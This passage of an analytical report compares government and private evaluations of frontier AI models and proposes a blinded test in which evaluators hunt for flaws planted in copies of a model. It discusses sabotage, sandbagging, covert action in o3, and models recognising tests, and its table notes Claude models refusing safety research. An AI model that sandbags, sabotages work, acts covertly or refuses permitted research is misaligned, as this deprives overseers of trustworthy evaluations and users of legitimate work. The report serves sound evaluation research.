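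OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the investigation informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its findings and help identify changes to its technology and policies. The planned fixes were outside METR's scope, so its report does not show whether they work.

### Comparing the evaluations

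The table compares the practical terms of six evaluations and what happened after them.

| Evaluation | Access | Time or amount of testing | What the evaluator published | What changed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, four models | Chains of thought for the Claude models but not GPT-5 | Five sets of scenarios | Methods, results and limitations | Later Claude models rarely refused safety research, though the tests may not be the reason |
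| UK AISI, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Pre-release versions, with chains of thought | 297 scenarios | A summary and a full report | No change reported |
| UK AISI, hacking tests | Misuse filters switched off | 122 runs of seven models | An account of the incident about a week later | UK AISI changed its own procedures |
| METR, Opus 4.6 risk report | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers from staff | Two weeks to a first draft | Two versions of its review, which Anthropic could have vetoed | Anthropic revised the risk report |
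| Apollo Research, o3 | Ability to edit the model's reasoning | Runs with and without remarks about being in a test | Rates of covert action | No change reported |
| METR, Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, but no use of the main model | Six days on site | A 91-page report, subject to OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI used the findings in its own investigation |

Of the developer responses in the table, the most direct is Anthropic's revision of its report. That is a modest result, but the table probably understates evaluators' influence, because a developer can fix a flaw before release, as some have after government tests, without saying who found it.

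The table can't show whether government or private evaluators are better at finding flaws. UK AISI mostly tested how models behave, while METR mostly examined a company's argument and the aftermath of an attack. Access also varied as much within each group as between the two.

UK AISI and METR both examined Opus 4.6 for sabotage, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison between government and private evaluators. They reached compatible conclusions using different methods, which is mildly reassuring. But both warned that the model may recognize tests, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

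Developers also decided who could take part. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them, and a company with more to hide might not have invited anyone. The published cases may therefore come from the more cooperative developers, or from incidents that companies could no longer keep secret.

Classified results are also missing from the public record. If the American center has found that a model gives serious help with a nuclear or biological weapon, it would have good reason to keep the details secret. The published government findings could then look much milder than the classified ones. The opposite is also possible, and outsiders can't tell whether a classified evaluation was any good.

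Real evaluations have no answer key, so when UK AISI reports no sabotage, the model may be safe or the test may have missed the problem. An evaluator that reports more problems may be more skilled or may raise more false alarms, as the team in the sandbagging game did.

### A head-to-head test

A fair comparison would give both kinds of evaluator the same models, access and time, and would plant the flaws in advance. The sandbagging game is a good template, and a larger version could work like this:

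1. An organization with no stake in the outcome makes many copies of a recent model. It plants a different flaw in each of half the copies, such as a hidden ability or a tendency to sabotage certain work. It gives the others harmless oddities so that strange behavior alone doesn't reveal the answer.
2. Several teams of government staff and several private teams examine the copies, with equal computing and the same number of person-hours. Contractors working under officials could form a third group.
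3. Every team starts with black-box access. It records its verdicts, then receives gray-box access and finally white-box access and training records. The organizers can then measure what each increase in access adds.
4. For each copy, the team estimates the probability of a flaw and submits its evidence. Referees who don't know which team wrote a report judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. The organizers publish the flaws found, the false alarms and the cost for each group.

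Taylor and colleagues set a demanding standard for success. Their evaluators had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to every honest one, with evidence that the referee could follow. A similar rule would stop a team from winning by accusing every model.

The test would have to be large. If government teams found 60% of the flaws and private teams found 40%, each group would need to examine nearly 100 flawed copies for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards. If the true rates were 90% and 50%, about 20 would be enough. A game with five models could show which methods fail badly, but it would be too small to rank evaluators. Each group would also need several teams, so that the test doesn't just compare one talented team with another.

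The cost looks manageable. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the evaluators had 32 person-hours per model. At that pace, testing 100 flawed copies and 100 sound ones would take 6,400 person-hours, or about 40 months of one person's time. At the $29,000 a month implied by IFP's estimate, labor would cost about $1.2 million for each group of evaluators. The evaluators in the game did badly, though, so a useful test might have to allow two or three times as long.

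Organizers could run a pilot on an open model without a developer's permission, since both *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game used Meta's Llama 3.3. They would have to plant new flaws, because the answers to the existing games are public. A test on a closed frontier model would be more realistic, but its developer would have to make the altered copies or let the organizers make them on its servers.

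Even a large test would measure only evaluators' skill, because teams that know they are being tested have no developer or minister to please and so no reason to soften a verdict. Evaluators, like AI models, may behave better when they know they are being tested. To measure how evaluators respond to pressure, organizers could occasionally slip an altered model into their ordinary work without warning, under rules that all sides had accepted beforehand. The evaluator would believe that a real customer, release date and its own next contract depended on the report. If it found planted flaws in the announced test but left similar ones out of its ordinary reports, the cause would probably be its incentives, which more access or better tools would not fix.
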